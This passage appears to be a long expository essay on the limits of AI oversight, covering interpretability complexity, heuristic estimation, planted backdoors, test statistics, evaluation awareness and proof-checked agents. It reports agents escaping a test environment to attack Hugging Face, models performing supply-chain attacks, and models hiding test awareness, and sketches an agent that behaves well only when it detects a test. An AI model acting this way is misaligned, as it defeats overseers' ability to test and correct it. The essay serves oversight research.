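Suppose four hidden neurons add 3, 2, 1 and −4 to a network's score on some input, and the network presses if the score is at least 2. The total is 2, so it presses. The first neuron alone gives a score of 3, so it is a sufficient circuit of size 1.

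This example is easy because the neurons are all in one layer. With several layers, deleting a neuron changes what later neurons receive, so we cannot judge each one separately. A network with 300 neurons has about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ sets of ten, and every known method needs an impractically long search on some networks. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. It remains hard for shallow networks, and no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible. But because it is in NP, researchers could translate it into a logical formula and use existing solvers, which often work well in practice.

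A circuit that is sufficient on one input may mislead on another. Suppose that on a second input the four neurons add 3, 0, 0 and −4. The network scores −1, so it waits, but an overseer who relied on the circuit containing only the first neuron would predict that it presses.

A circuit that predicts every output must agree with the network on all inputs. Finding a small circuit that does this is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because even checking a candidate means comparing it with the network on every input. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits matched a network on researchers' test data but failed on other inputs.

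An easier task is to find a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron whose removal would change the output. We can delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restore the last one. This takes at most one run per neuron. If we delete the neurons in the first example from last to first, the score goes from 2 to 6, 5, 3 and finally 0, so we restore the first neuron, and it alone is the circuit. If we start by deleting the first neuron, the score falls to −1, so we restore it, and the circuit is the whole network. Adolfi and colleagues note that a well-known automated method also removes components one by one, which may be why it finds useful circuits in some cases and needlessly large ones in others.

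Two other tasks are practical. An overseer can find every neuron that is active on one list of inputs and inactive on another by running the network on both lists. For a known input, the overseer can also check whether a decision would stay the same if any combination of neurons from a small group were removed. For a group of 20, this takes about a million runs.

These theorems limit the search for short explanations more than they limit prediction. The whole network is always a sufficient circuit for every input, and replay runs that network without finding a smaller circuit. The theorems also leave open whether trained networks have a structure that makes short explanations easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experiments so far suggest otherwise.

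### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Researchers who find an explanation that seems to hold on all inputs still have to test whether it does. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes how to turn an explanation into a proof that a network's accuracy is at least a given figure. Better explanations lead to proofs that need less computation.

The networks in that study were small transformers that had learned to output the largest of several numbers. A network that takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and running it on all of them gives its exact accuracy. This is a valid proof, but it is long and requires no understanding of how the network works.

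Now suppose researchers have worked out that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A simplified proof could then have two parts:

1. For each of the 2,016 pairs of different numbers, check that the larger one gets at least 100 times as much attention as the smaller. If every pair passes, the largest number always gets at least 97 per cent of the attention.
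2. For each of the 64 numbers, check that the network outputs it when it gets 97 per cent of the attention, whatever the other 3 per cent adds.

These 2,080 checks replace 16.8 million runs, but the bound may be lower than the true accuracy. If the pair 40 and 41 fails the first check, the proof can't guarantee the answer for any input that contains 40 and has 41 as its largest number. There are 20,174 such inputs, so the guaranteed accuracy falls by 0.12 percentage points, even if the network gets them all right. If all 63 pairs of neighbouring numbers failed, the proof could guarantee an accuracy of only 93.9 per cent.

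The paper reports preliminary evidence that understanding a network shortens proofs. It also uses the tightness of the bound to grade explanations, since a proof based on a poor explanation leaves more inputs unaccounted for. A researcher cannot improve this grade by choosing convenient test inputs, because the proof has to cover every input.

The main obstacle was an accumulation of small errors with no apparent structure. Suppose a network gives the right answer as long as ten small leftover terms add up to less than 0.5, and each term is between −0.1 and 0.1. A proof that uses no other information about the terms must allow for a total of 1, so it fails. But if the terms are all 0.1 in size with unrelated signs, their total will usually be only about 0.3.

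The study covered only transformers with a single attention layer and no other kind of layer, and even for these the researchers could not greatly shorten the part of the proof about copying. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes criteria for good explanations of neural networks, cites later extensions of the method. An accuracy bound also leaves open what the network does on the inputs it gets wrong. A network known to be right on at least 99 per cent of inputs could still press on the rest.

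### Estimating without proof or sampling

The researchers who developed the compact proofs suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, develops such estimates and calls an algorithm that produces them a heuristic estimator. The algorithm takes a mathematical expression, such as a network's average output, and an argument about that expression, and returns an estimate of its value. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) argues that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it could then correct them.

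The following network shows how this can work:

```
def network(x, y):
    a = relu(0.6 * x + 0.8 * y)
    b = relu(0.8 * x - 0.6 * y)
    return a + b
```

Suppose *x* and *y* are independent random numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted sum inside each ReLU then has the same distribution, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. A ReLU turns the negative half of this distribution into 0, which leaves an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The network's average output is therefore about 0.798, which we calculated without running it.

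We can use the same method to estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs. Suppose the network presses when its output is above 6. The two weighted sums are independent, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so their total has a normal distribution with standard deviation √2. Ignoring some far rarer cases, the network presses when this total is above 6, which happens for about one input in 90,000. Someone testing random inputs would need about 90,000 runs on average to see one press.

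The accuracy of such estimates depends on which facts we track. If we knew only the average and standard deviation of the final output, and assumed it was also normally distributed, we would estimate one press in about 7 billion inputs. That estimate is wrong by a factor of more than 70,000 because the ReLUs make the output's distribution lopsided.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example with a larger saving. If a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to detect it, but someone who knew this structure could estimate each event's probability separately, with about three million runs in total.

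### Why ARC avoids generalising from examples

ARC wants estimators to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that they deduce a network's behaviour from its structure without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output over all *n*-bit inputs is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only the inputs it had checked and estimate 100/2^*n*, which is almost 0, unless it also received an explanation of why the network outputs 1.

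The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is worried about networks that behave well on the inputs people are likely to test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary tests would not reveal this failure, however many were run. A failure that is very rare in testing may also become common when conditions change.

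ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as sampling in the same time. The explanation would be at most roughly as long as the network, and it might not make sense to a human. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Even if the conjecture is true, an overseer would still have to find the explanation.

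### Results against sampling

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center reported mechanistic algorithms that competed with sampling on several mathematical problems, including estimating how likely a random assignment is to satisfy a random logical formula. It also reported progress on small trained two-layer networks.

The clearest results so far concern untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. It presents an algorithm that uses a given network's weights to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs.

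The algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and works out how each layer transforms it. It describes the distribution with numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages of the units, and second-order cumulants measure how the units vary together. Higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution, like the lopsidedness in the example above. The algorithm calculates exactly how multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants, but it approximates the effect of the ReLUs. The approximation becomes more accurate as the algorithm tracks higher orders.

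Let *n* be the number of units in each layer and ε the error we accept. Sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε², because it needs about 1/ε² runs, each with about *n*² operations. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/ε², which is faster by a factor of *n*. The theorem holds on average over random weights, for networks with a fixed number of layers and a small enough ε. It also assumes polynomial activation functions instead of ReLUs, though the experiments used ReLUs.

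In tests on networks with 256 units per layer, the researchers compared the estimates with averages from about 17 billion runs. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm had a mean squared error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, they did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. The algorithm also often took longer to run than sampling, partly because nobody had optimised it for the hardware.

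The advantage was greater for rare events. The researchers made the network output 1 if a final total exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, then estimated how often it would output 1. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs, their algorithm had a typical error below 30 per cent for events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000. Such an event usually wouldn't occur in that many sampled runs, and guessing zero would be more accurate than sampling. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Barceló and colleagues, which concerns methods that must work on every network, including ones designed to be difficult.

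The methods do not yet extend to trained networks in general. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the algorithm first treats each layer's activity as roughly normal, then corrects for the simplest deviations. Training can make particular complicated deviations important, and the algorithm would need some kind of advice about which ones to track. Hilton's team had earlier tested language models with one to four layers. In those tests, importance sampling, which runs the model mostly on inputs likely to produce a given rare output, gave more accurate estimates of how likely rare outputs were than methods that did not rely on finding such inputs.

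In the personal account *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and turning it into advice. The researcher says continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

### Networks that someone has built to hide a behaviour

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network can contain behaviour that no efficient algorithm can find, even with access to all the weights. This limits any method meant to work on every network, including heuristic estimation. In response, ARC proposes watching the network during training and recording each structure as it forms, because the finished weights may not reveal it.

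The theorem applies to networks deliberately built to hide a behaviour. It does not show that ordinary training produces such networks, or that unwanted behaviour in an ordinarily trained network is equally hard to find.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this kind of secrecy is impossible if the hidden rule can influence training only through the labels on the training examples. The training procedure must then learn the rule from those examples, so an overseer with as many labelled examples of the same kind could run the same procedure and learn it too. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples can't enter the network this way.

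An overseer who doesn't know about a hidden behaviour is unlikely to have labelled examples of it, which makes this result less reassuring. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not automatically provide such examples, and that learning a rule from examples is a different task from discovering that the rule exists. The theorem shows only that cryptography will not prevent an overseer who has the examples from learning the rule.

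### Testing explanations on new inputs

Most networks that overseers care about are far too large for the proofs and estimates above. Researchers can still test whether an explanation of a network helps them predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Such a test gives evidence of how useful the explanation is, but no guarantee that covers all inputs.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), researchers first identify the internal steps that lead a language model to correct answers on familiar inputs. They then predict that its answer to an unfamiliar input will be correct if the model goes through the same steps. They compare two methods of this kind with existing ones on five tasks. An overseer has to run the model on the new input to see these steps, and the run also reveals the answer. The methods are therefore useful for judging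 answers that are hard to check, but they do not predict what the model will answer before it runs.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, came closer to forecasting behaviour. They trained hundreds of small transformers on simple artificial tasks in which several rules fit the training data perfectly. For example, a model might have to recognise correctly nested brackets when every incorrect training example has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. It could learn either to check the nesting or just to count. The two rules would give different answers only on new inputs such as ")(", which has equal counts but incorrect nesting.

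The researchers recorded which parts of the familiar inputs each model attended to, and used these patterns to successfully predict which rule it would follow on unfamiliar inputs. Replaying the models on familiar inputs and comparing their answers could not have revealed the rule, since models with different rules gave the same answers there.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the models to test whether the attention patterns caused the behaviour that those patterns predicted. In some cases, the patterns suppressed the rule instead of supporting it. An overseer can therefore predict behaviour correctly from a sign inside a network while misunderstanding what that sign does. Similarly, a fever can be used to predict an illness even though it is helping the body fight that illness.

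Such predictions are reliable only for networks similar to those in which researchers have already seen the sign and the behaviour together. Li and colleagues had hundreds of models trained on the same task, while an overseer of a large language model may have only one. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes the approach as promising but says that detecting failures on unfamiliar inputs remains a significant challenge for interpretability.

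## What testing a model can and cannot establish

Developers rarely have a proof or a full explanation of what a large model does, so they mostly judge it by testing. In an evaluation, someone runs a copy of the model on a finite set of chosen inputs and records what it does. If the model presses the button in one of these runs, the overseer knows that it can. If it never does, the overseer has learned how it behaves on those inputs, and with those seeds if it samples at random, but has proved nothing about other inputs or seeds.

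### Safety as a statement about every input

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, put this in the notation of logic. They write Viol(P, x, s) for the claim that program P breaks a given rule when it runs on input x for s steps. Anyone can check one such claim by running P for s steps. P is unsafe if

∃x ∃s Viol(P, x, s),

which means "there is an input x and a number of steps s for which P breaks the rule". P is safe if

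∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s),

which means "for every x and every s, P does not break the rule".

Logicians call the first kind of statement Σ₁ and the second Π₁. The letters come from an older notation in which logicians wrote "there is" as a sum, because it works like an endless "or", and "for every" as a product, because it works like an endless "and". The 1 means that the statement begins with a single block of these phrases, all of the same kind. A statement that begins "there is an x such that for every s" has two blocks, so it is Σ₂.

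Testing can therefore confirm that P is unsafe, but establishing that P is safe requires a proof, because each passed test shows ¬Viol(P, x, s) for only one x and one s.

Tests chosen by a trained model can still miss violations. Kang and Kim consider a search in which a trained model proposes inputs, a checker runs the program on each, and a fixed rule determines when to stop. They prove that if no procedure can decide which programs are unsafe, every such search misses infinitely many unsafe programs. If a search missed only finitely many, someone could list them and combine the list with the search to decide which programs are unsafe. The same argument applies to the safe programs that a proof system misses. A better model finds violations sooner, but no model can ensure that every program that passes the search is safe.

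In their main example, from July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, but the agents got out through the service that supplied them with software packages, using a chain of weaknesses that no test had covered.

Kang and Kim count a statement as assured only if someone has a proof of it, with no degrees in between. By that definition, passing a million tests gives no more assurance that a model will pass the next one than passing ten does. This standard is too strict for most purposes, because an overseer who cannot rule out failure may still want to know how often to expect it.

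### What a clean record guarantees

If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. This is because a model that fails each test with probability *p* passes all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about e⁻³, or 5 per cent, when *p* is 3/*n*, and smaller when *p* is larger. The confidence level means that a model with a failure rate above 3/*n* would pass every test at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that this particular model's failure rate is below 3/*n*.

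After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.0003, or about one failure in 3,300 uses. If people then use the model a billion times, as many as 300,000 failures would be consistent with the test results. A model that fails once in a million uses has a 99 per cent chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and would then fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. To lower the limit to one expected failure in a billion uses, the overseer would need three billion tests without a failure. Greater confidence requires comparatively few extra tests, since going from 95 to 99.9 per cent confidence only raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 6.9/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests.

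A reported failure rate of zero therefore means little without the number of trials. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0 per cent. Zero failures in 50 trials would be consistent with a true rate of almost 6 per cent, while zero in 1,000 would put it below 0.3 per cent. Either would be a large improvement on 48 per cent, but an agent that exceeded its authority in even 0.3 per cent of difficult tasks could do so often in widespread use.

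### When the tests differ from use

The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on the model's failure rate only for inputs like those in the tests. Suppose an agent fails in 1 per cent of conversations longer than 100 messages, and never in shorter ones. Long conversations make up one in 1,000 tests but one in ten real uses. The agent then has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests, yet it will fail about a million times in a billion uses, more than three times the upper bound of 300,000 calculated from the rule.

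The overseer can correct for a limited difference between the tests and actual use. If no kind of input is more than K times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most K times the rate in the tests, so the limit becomes 3K/*n*. Here K is 100, so the limit rises from 0.03 to 3 per cent, which is correct but not very helpful. If people use the model in a way that the tests left out, no value of K is large enough and the tests give no limit.

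The trials must also be independent, which 10,000 rewordings of one question are not. Attackers are a further problem because they search for inputs that make the model fail, however rare those inputs are in ordinary use. Kang and Kim object to treating assumptions about how data arise as if they were axioms. An overseer who relies on the 3/*n* rule needs evidence from outside the tests that the tests resemble use.

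Astra's score of zero did not hold in every other test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to Forkast, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in simulated environments, including pushing malicious code into software repositories. The system card acknowledges that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

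### Nayebi's test over a limited number of steps

A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) considers whether an agent that a hacker may have altered will ever violate corrigibility in a given environment. The halting problem makes this undecidable when there is no time limit, but Nayebi argues that an overseer can check safety efficiently by looking only a limited number of steps ahead.

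Nayebi describes a test for whether an agent commits a violation within H steps. The test runs in randomised polynomial time, which means that it uses random numbers, its running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the code it checks, and it has only a small probability of giving a wrong answer. It simulates the agent in its environment for H steps and records 1 if the agent commits a violation and 0 otherwise. It repeats this with new random numbers, adds noise to each result to protect private data, and returns "safe" if the average is below one quarter.

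This is consistent with the lower bound for always-correct checkers, which rules out a checker that is much faster than replay on every program. Nayebi's test is no faster than replay, since each run simulates all H steps. It takes polynomial time only because he lets H grow at most polynomially with the length of the code. The lower bound relies on programs whose number of steps can double with each extra bit of code, and with a horizon that long his test would take exponential time too. The bound also doesn't apply directly to his test, because the test can occasionally be wrong.

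However, the test can pass agents that are unsafe by Nayebi's own definition, contrary to his claim that it decides safety. He defines an agent as safe if the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. If an agent commits a violation in one run out of ten, the average will be close to 0.1, and the agent will almost always pass.

Lowering the threshold would not solve this. An agent could set each variable in a logical formula to true or false at random, and misbehave if the result satisfies the formula. Such an agent is safe by Nayebi's definition exactly when the formula has no solution. A test that was reliable for every such agent would therefore solve 3-SAT in randomised polynomial time, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible.

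Such a test can distinguish agents that never commit a violation from those that commit one in at least half of their runs. An overseer who cares about rarer violations needs more runs, and the 3/*n* limit applies again after *n* clean ones. If neither the agent nor the environment uses random numbers, a single replay of H steps shows whether the agent commits a violation within those steps.

In either case, the overseer needs a program for the environment as well as the agent. For an email assistant, that means simulating its users and suppliers, and the result depends on how well the simulation matches them.

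### An agent that behaves well only in tests

Tests can also fail to resemble use because the agent notices the difference. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A program that exploits it can be very simple:

```
def agent(message):
    if looks_like_a_test(message):
        return "wait"
    return "press"
```

Like the diagonal program, this agent defeats a method of prediction, but it needs much less to do so. The diagonal program needs either the overseer's forecast or the code that produces it and enough time to run that code. This agent needs only a cue, such as a multiple-choice question or an implausible story about a company that doesn't exist. It can succeed without any information about the overseer's method.

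This agent is also easier to catch. An overseer who understands `looks_like_a_test` can predict every answer, and one who doesn't can replay the agent on a real message and see it press. The overseer only goes wrong by assuming that the agent will behave in use as it did in tests. No theorem prevents an overseer from building a test that looks exactly like use to the agent.

An agent must recognise tests very reliably to hide frequent misbehaviour. Suppose it presses in 1 per cent of the situations it takes to be real, never presses when it suspects a test, and never mistakes real use for a test. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, it will press about ten times in 10,000 tests. If it recognises 99.99 per cent, it will almost certainly not press in any of them.

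### How well models recognise tests

One way to measure how well a model recognises tests is to show it transcripts and ask whether each came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts. It scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

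The scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Even Opus 4.6 would therefore rank about one pair in nine incorrectly. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 with nine earlier models, or 0.95 on agent transcripts, but they used different transcripts and questions.

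Such differences can affect the results a good deal. Li and colleagues found that all the models they compared rated conversations written by Claude models as more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Among real conversations, the identity of the model that wrote them explained about 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings, although it should have made no difference. They also stress that they measured an ability. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may do so without acting on it.

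A second way is to count how often a model mentions the possibility of a test without being asked. Several measurements from 2025 found frequent or rising mentions:

- Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, as Li and colleagues recount.
- Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run.
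- Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also cited in *EvalDetectBench*, reported a rise from 20 to 80 per cent over the course of training.

These percentages come from different tests, so they do not show which model is the most aware.

A fall in how often models mention being tested can also mislead. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after each interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. But the share of interactions in which the model mentioned testing unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. Counting mentions alone would have suggested that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

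System cards from 2026 continue to report that models show awareness of being tested. Anthropic calls the rate in Claude Mythos 5 significant and says the model does not always state this awareness. It found significantly more explicit mentions in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI says Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The absence of any mention of testing is therefore weaker evidence than before that a model is unaware of it.

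### Looking for recognition inside the model

An overseer with the weights might hope to detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. The web page *Evaluation Awareness* summarises Anthropic's attempt to do this by examining the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview. In about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that the model was considering whether it might be in a test.

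Such signs are hard to verify because nobody knows independently what the model recognised. To create a label for this, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that print the symbol § whenever they believe someone is testing them. They then trained it to print the symbol in its answers but not to discuss tests in its reasoning.

When the prompt told the model that it was one of these invented models, it printed the symbol on 99.7 per cent of the multiple-choice exam questions in MMLU, but on only 5.0 per cent of harmful requests from the safety test HarmBench and 14.8 per cent of real conversations. When the prompt also stated that the interaction was an evaluation, the figure for HarmBench rose to 94.3 per cent. The model therefore seems to print the symbol when it takes a prompt for a test, and it seems to have recognised exam questions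 much more readily than requests designed to test its safety.

The researchers then tried to predict whether the model would print the symbol, using the model's internal activity before the symbol appeared. They used 10 linear probes (which look for a particular direction in the activity), 22 measures that translate the activity into likely words, and a second model trained to answer questions about the activity. None consistently did better than chance.

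This test used one artificially trained model, and the researchers built the methods on the original version of Qwen so that the methods would not simply learn to detect the symbol. Other methods may do better, but Donnelly and colleagues consider their setting easy in several respects because the model relied on obvious cues. Rerunning the model on the same prompt with the same seed would have predicted the symbol exactly, while current ways of reading the weights did not.

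### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's recognition that it is being tested undermines the test only if this recognition changes its behaviour. Researchers can check this by altering the model's internal activity so that it treats a situation as more or less like a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested sometimes made misaligned actions more likely. In those cases, the model had behaved better in the ordinary test than it would if it believed the situation was real.

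Other effects have been smaller. In a 2026 study cited by Donnelly and colleagues, Knecht and colleagues edited the reasoning of models with public weights to add or remove remarks about being tested. This changed the models' answers slightly at most. Anthropic likewise found only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.8, though it considered the trend worth watching. In the tests of specification gaming, where models exploit loopholes in their instructions, models very rarely mentioned being tested.

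Overseers can make tests more like real use. Li and colleagues describe a method from OpenAI that takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. When they tried it, traces of the original model remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. The method also suits chatbots better than agents, because an agent's new actions may need replies that nobody recorded.

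### Arvan's argument from infinitely many interpretations

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that no test, however realistic, could show what a model has learned. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he compares two rules that a language model might have acquired:

- Tell humans the truth.
- Tell humans the truth until I gain power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lie to achieve my goals.

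Before that date, both rules fit every possible observation. Arvan points out that a model could face an endless variety of situations and researchers can examine only a few. He concludes that infinitely many harmful interpretations of a goal will always fit the evidence, so researchers can't know whether a model has learned one of them until it misbehaves. He thinks neither testing nor interpretability can solve this problem.

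The date has now passed without any model gaining such power, which refutes the second rule but not the same rule with a later date. Arvan is right that finite observations never single out one rule, which philosophers call the problem of induction. In 1955, Nelson Goodman gave a similar example using the invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date and found to be green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but an emerald first examined after that date would be grue only if it were blue.

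Arvan's argument concerns someone who has only a record of behaviour, so it does not depend on undecidability, which limits what a general method can work out from a program's code. Both of Arvan's rules are easy to compute, and anyone who saw them written as programs could tell them apart at once. The same problem would arise for a device with two possible states, about which a computer can decide everything.

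His extension of the argument to interpretability is therefore much weaker, since evidence from the weights need not be a sample of situations. In the earlier example of a unit whose incoming weights are all negative, a few numbers were enough to establish that the network would never press, whatever the input. Nobody can yet establish honesty this way for a language model because the task is difficult, but the number of rules that fit the tests does not show that it is impossible.

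The argument from tests would also apply to everything else people rely on. A bridge's 50-year record of carrying traffic is consistent with its collapsing next week, and a colleague's record of honesty is consistent with their lying when the right opportunity arises. Arvan partly accepts the comparison with people. He proposes to control AI as societies control people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But the evidence that such measures work is also a finite record, and it is consistent with deterrence failing in 2030. If the argument showed that testing is worthless, it would show the same about his alternative.

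People trust bridges and colleagues because they know more about them than how they have performed so far. Engineers understand how steel carries a load, and people know roughly how others think because they think in similar ways themselves. Overseers know much less about what training produces in a language model, and they have evidence that some models recognise when they are being tested. These are better reasons for concern than the fact that infinitely many rules fit the same test results, because they affect how likely it is that the model follows a harmful rule.

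Suppose an overseer initially gives a model a 60 per cent chance of being honest, a 39 per cent chance of being openly faulty and a 1 per cent chance of being deceptive. An openly faulty model fails each test with probability 1 per cent, while a deceptive one passes every test. An openly faulty model has only about one chance in 23,000 of passing 1,000 independent tests, so after 1,000 passes the overseer should be about 98.4 per cent confident that the model is honest.

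The probability of deception has meanwhile risen from 1 to about 1.6 per cent. Honesty was 60 times as probable as deception before the tests and still is, and a million more passes would not change that ratio. To change it, the overseer would need evidence on which honest and deceptive models differ, such as a test that the deceptive model does not recognise, or a fact about the model's training or weights.

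## Building agents whose behaviour can be proved

More tests may never separate an honest model from one that recognises every test. An overseer who helps to design the agent has another option, which is to accept only programs whose behaviour is easy to prove. One way is to put the agent inside a short program:

```
def gated(agent, message):
    action = run_for(agent, message, 1_000_000)
    if action == "reply":
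        return "reply"
    return "wait"
```

The function `run_for` runs `agent` for at most a million steps, keeps it from affecting anything outside the run, and returns its choice, or nothing if it has not finished. Whatever `agent` is, `gated` either replies or waits, so it never presses the button. The proof uses only the last three lines, so it holds even if `agent` is a language model whose weights nobody understands.

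The proof also holds for the diagonal program. If that program ran a predictor on the whole arrangement, got the forecast "wait" and chose to press, `gated` would still wait, as forecast. Rice's theorem doesn't forbid such a proof, because the proof covers only programs with this one structure.

### What a checker has to admit

Pérez-Acle's admission theorem, in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, states when a checker can work in this way. Suppose the checker must admit certain programs, such as a company's payroll software, must refuse every unsafe program, and may admit or refuse the rest. A checker that always reaches a verdict can meet these requirements if and only if some decidable set contains every program it must admit and none it must refuse. If the checker is allowed to never reach a verdict on some programs, a confirmable set is enough.

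The theorem holds because a checker can admit exactly the members of such a set, and the programs that any such checker admits form a set of this kind. It is useful because it doesn't require the checker to admit every safe program, the requirement that made the task impossible. Pérez-Acle's example is the set of programs with just two instructions, one that loads a number and one that returns it. Anyone can recognise these programs from their text, and they never do anything forbidden. The theorem doesn't show how to find a set large enough to be useful.

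### Programs that come with a proof

A checker can admit many more programs if their authors supply evidence. Consider this one:

```
n = 0
while True:
    n = n + 2
    if n == 7:
        press()
```

The program never stops, so watching it run can't prove that it never presses. But the statement "*n* is always even" does prove it. A checker only has to confirm that the starting value, 0, is even, that adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and that 7, the value that would trigger a press, is odd. Such a statement is quick to check, though it can be very hard to find.

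Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, used this difference to let an operating system's kernel, the core that controls the machine, run untrusted code. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and anyone who submits a program attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it. Necula and Lee called this proof-carrying code and tested it on several packet filters, small programs that select network traffic. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, after which the filter needed no further checks and ran faster than filters made by the other methods they compared. The main practical difficulty was producing the proofs.

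### The verifier in the Linux kernel

Linux's eBPF system lets people load small programs into the kernel, where a verifier looks for a proof that each program is safe, so the programmer doesn't have to supply one. According to eBPF Docs' *Verifier*, the verifier follows every path through a program and records the range of values that each register (a storage slot in the processor) could hold. If a register could hold any value from 10 to 30 and the program tests whether it is above 20, the verifier follows one path with 10 to 20 and another with 21 to 30. It rejects the program if any path could break a rule, for example by reading forbidden memory.

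The verifier also rejects a program if it has to inspect more than a million instructions, and it counts a loop's instructions again on each pass. It would therefore reject the ten-line agent from the first section if it had to allow for every starting number, because nobody knows how many times that agent's loop might repeat.

The kernel's verifier rejects some safe programs. In a proposal to the kernel's developers, Sun (2025) explained that it often fails to track how registers depend on one another. Simple range calculations for neural networks have the same weakness. Sun suggested that when the verifier cannot show that a program is safe, software outside the kernel should construct a proof for the kernel to check. With this change, 403 of 512 previously rejected programs passed. The kernel maintainer Starovoitov (2025) replied that many failures in the larger collection of about 1,500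 programs were similar, so the improvement may come from solving a few common problems.

Rejections also take up programmers' time. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections and found that the error message shows where the verifier stopped, not where the program lost the proof it needed. Even a programmer who knows that a program is safe may be unsure how to get the verifier to accept it.

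### Verified software

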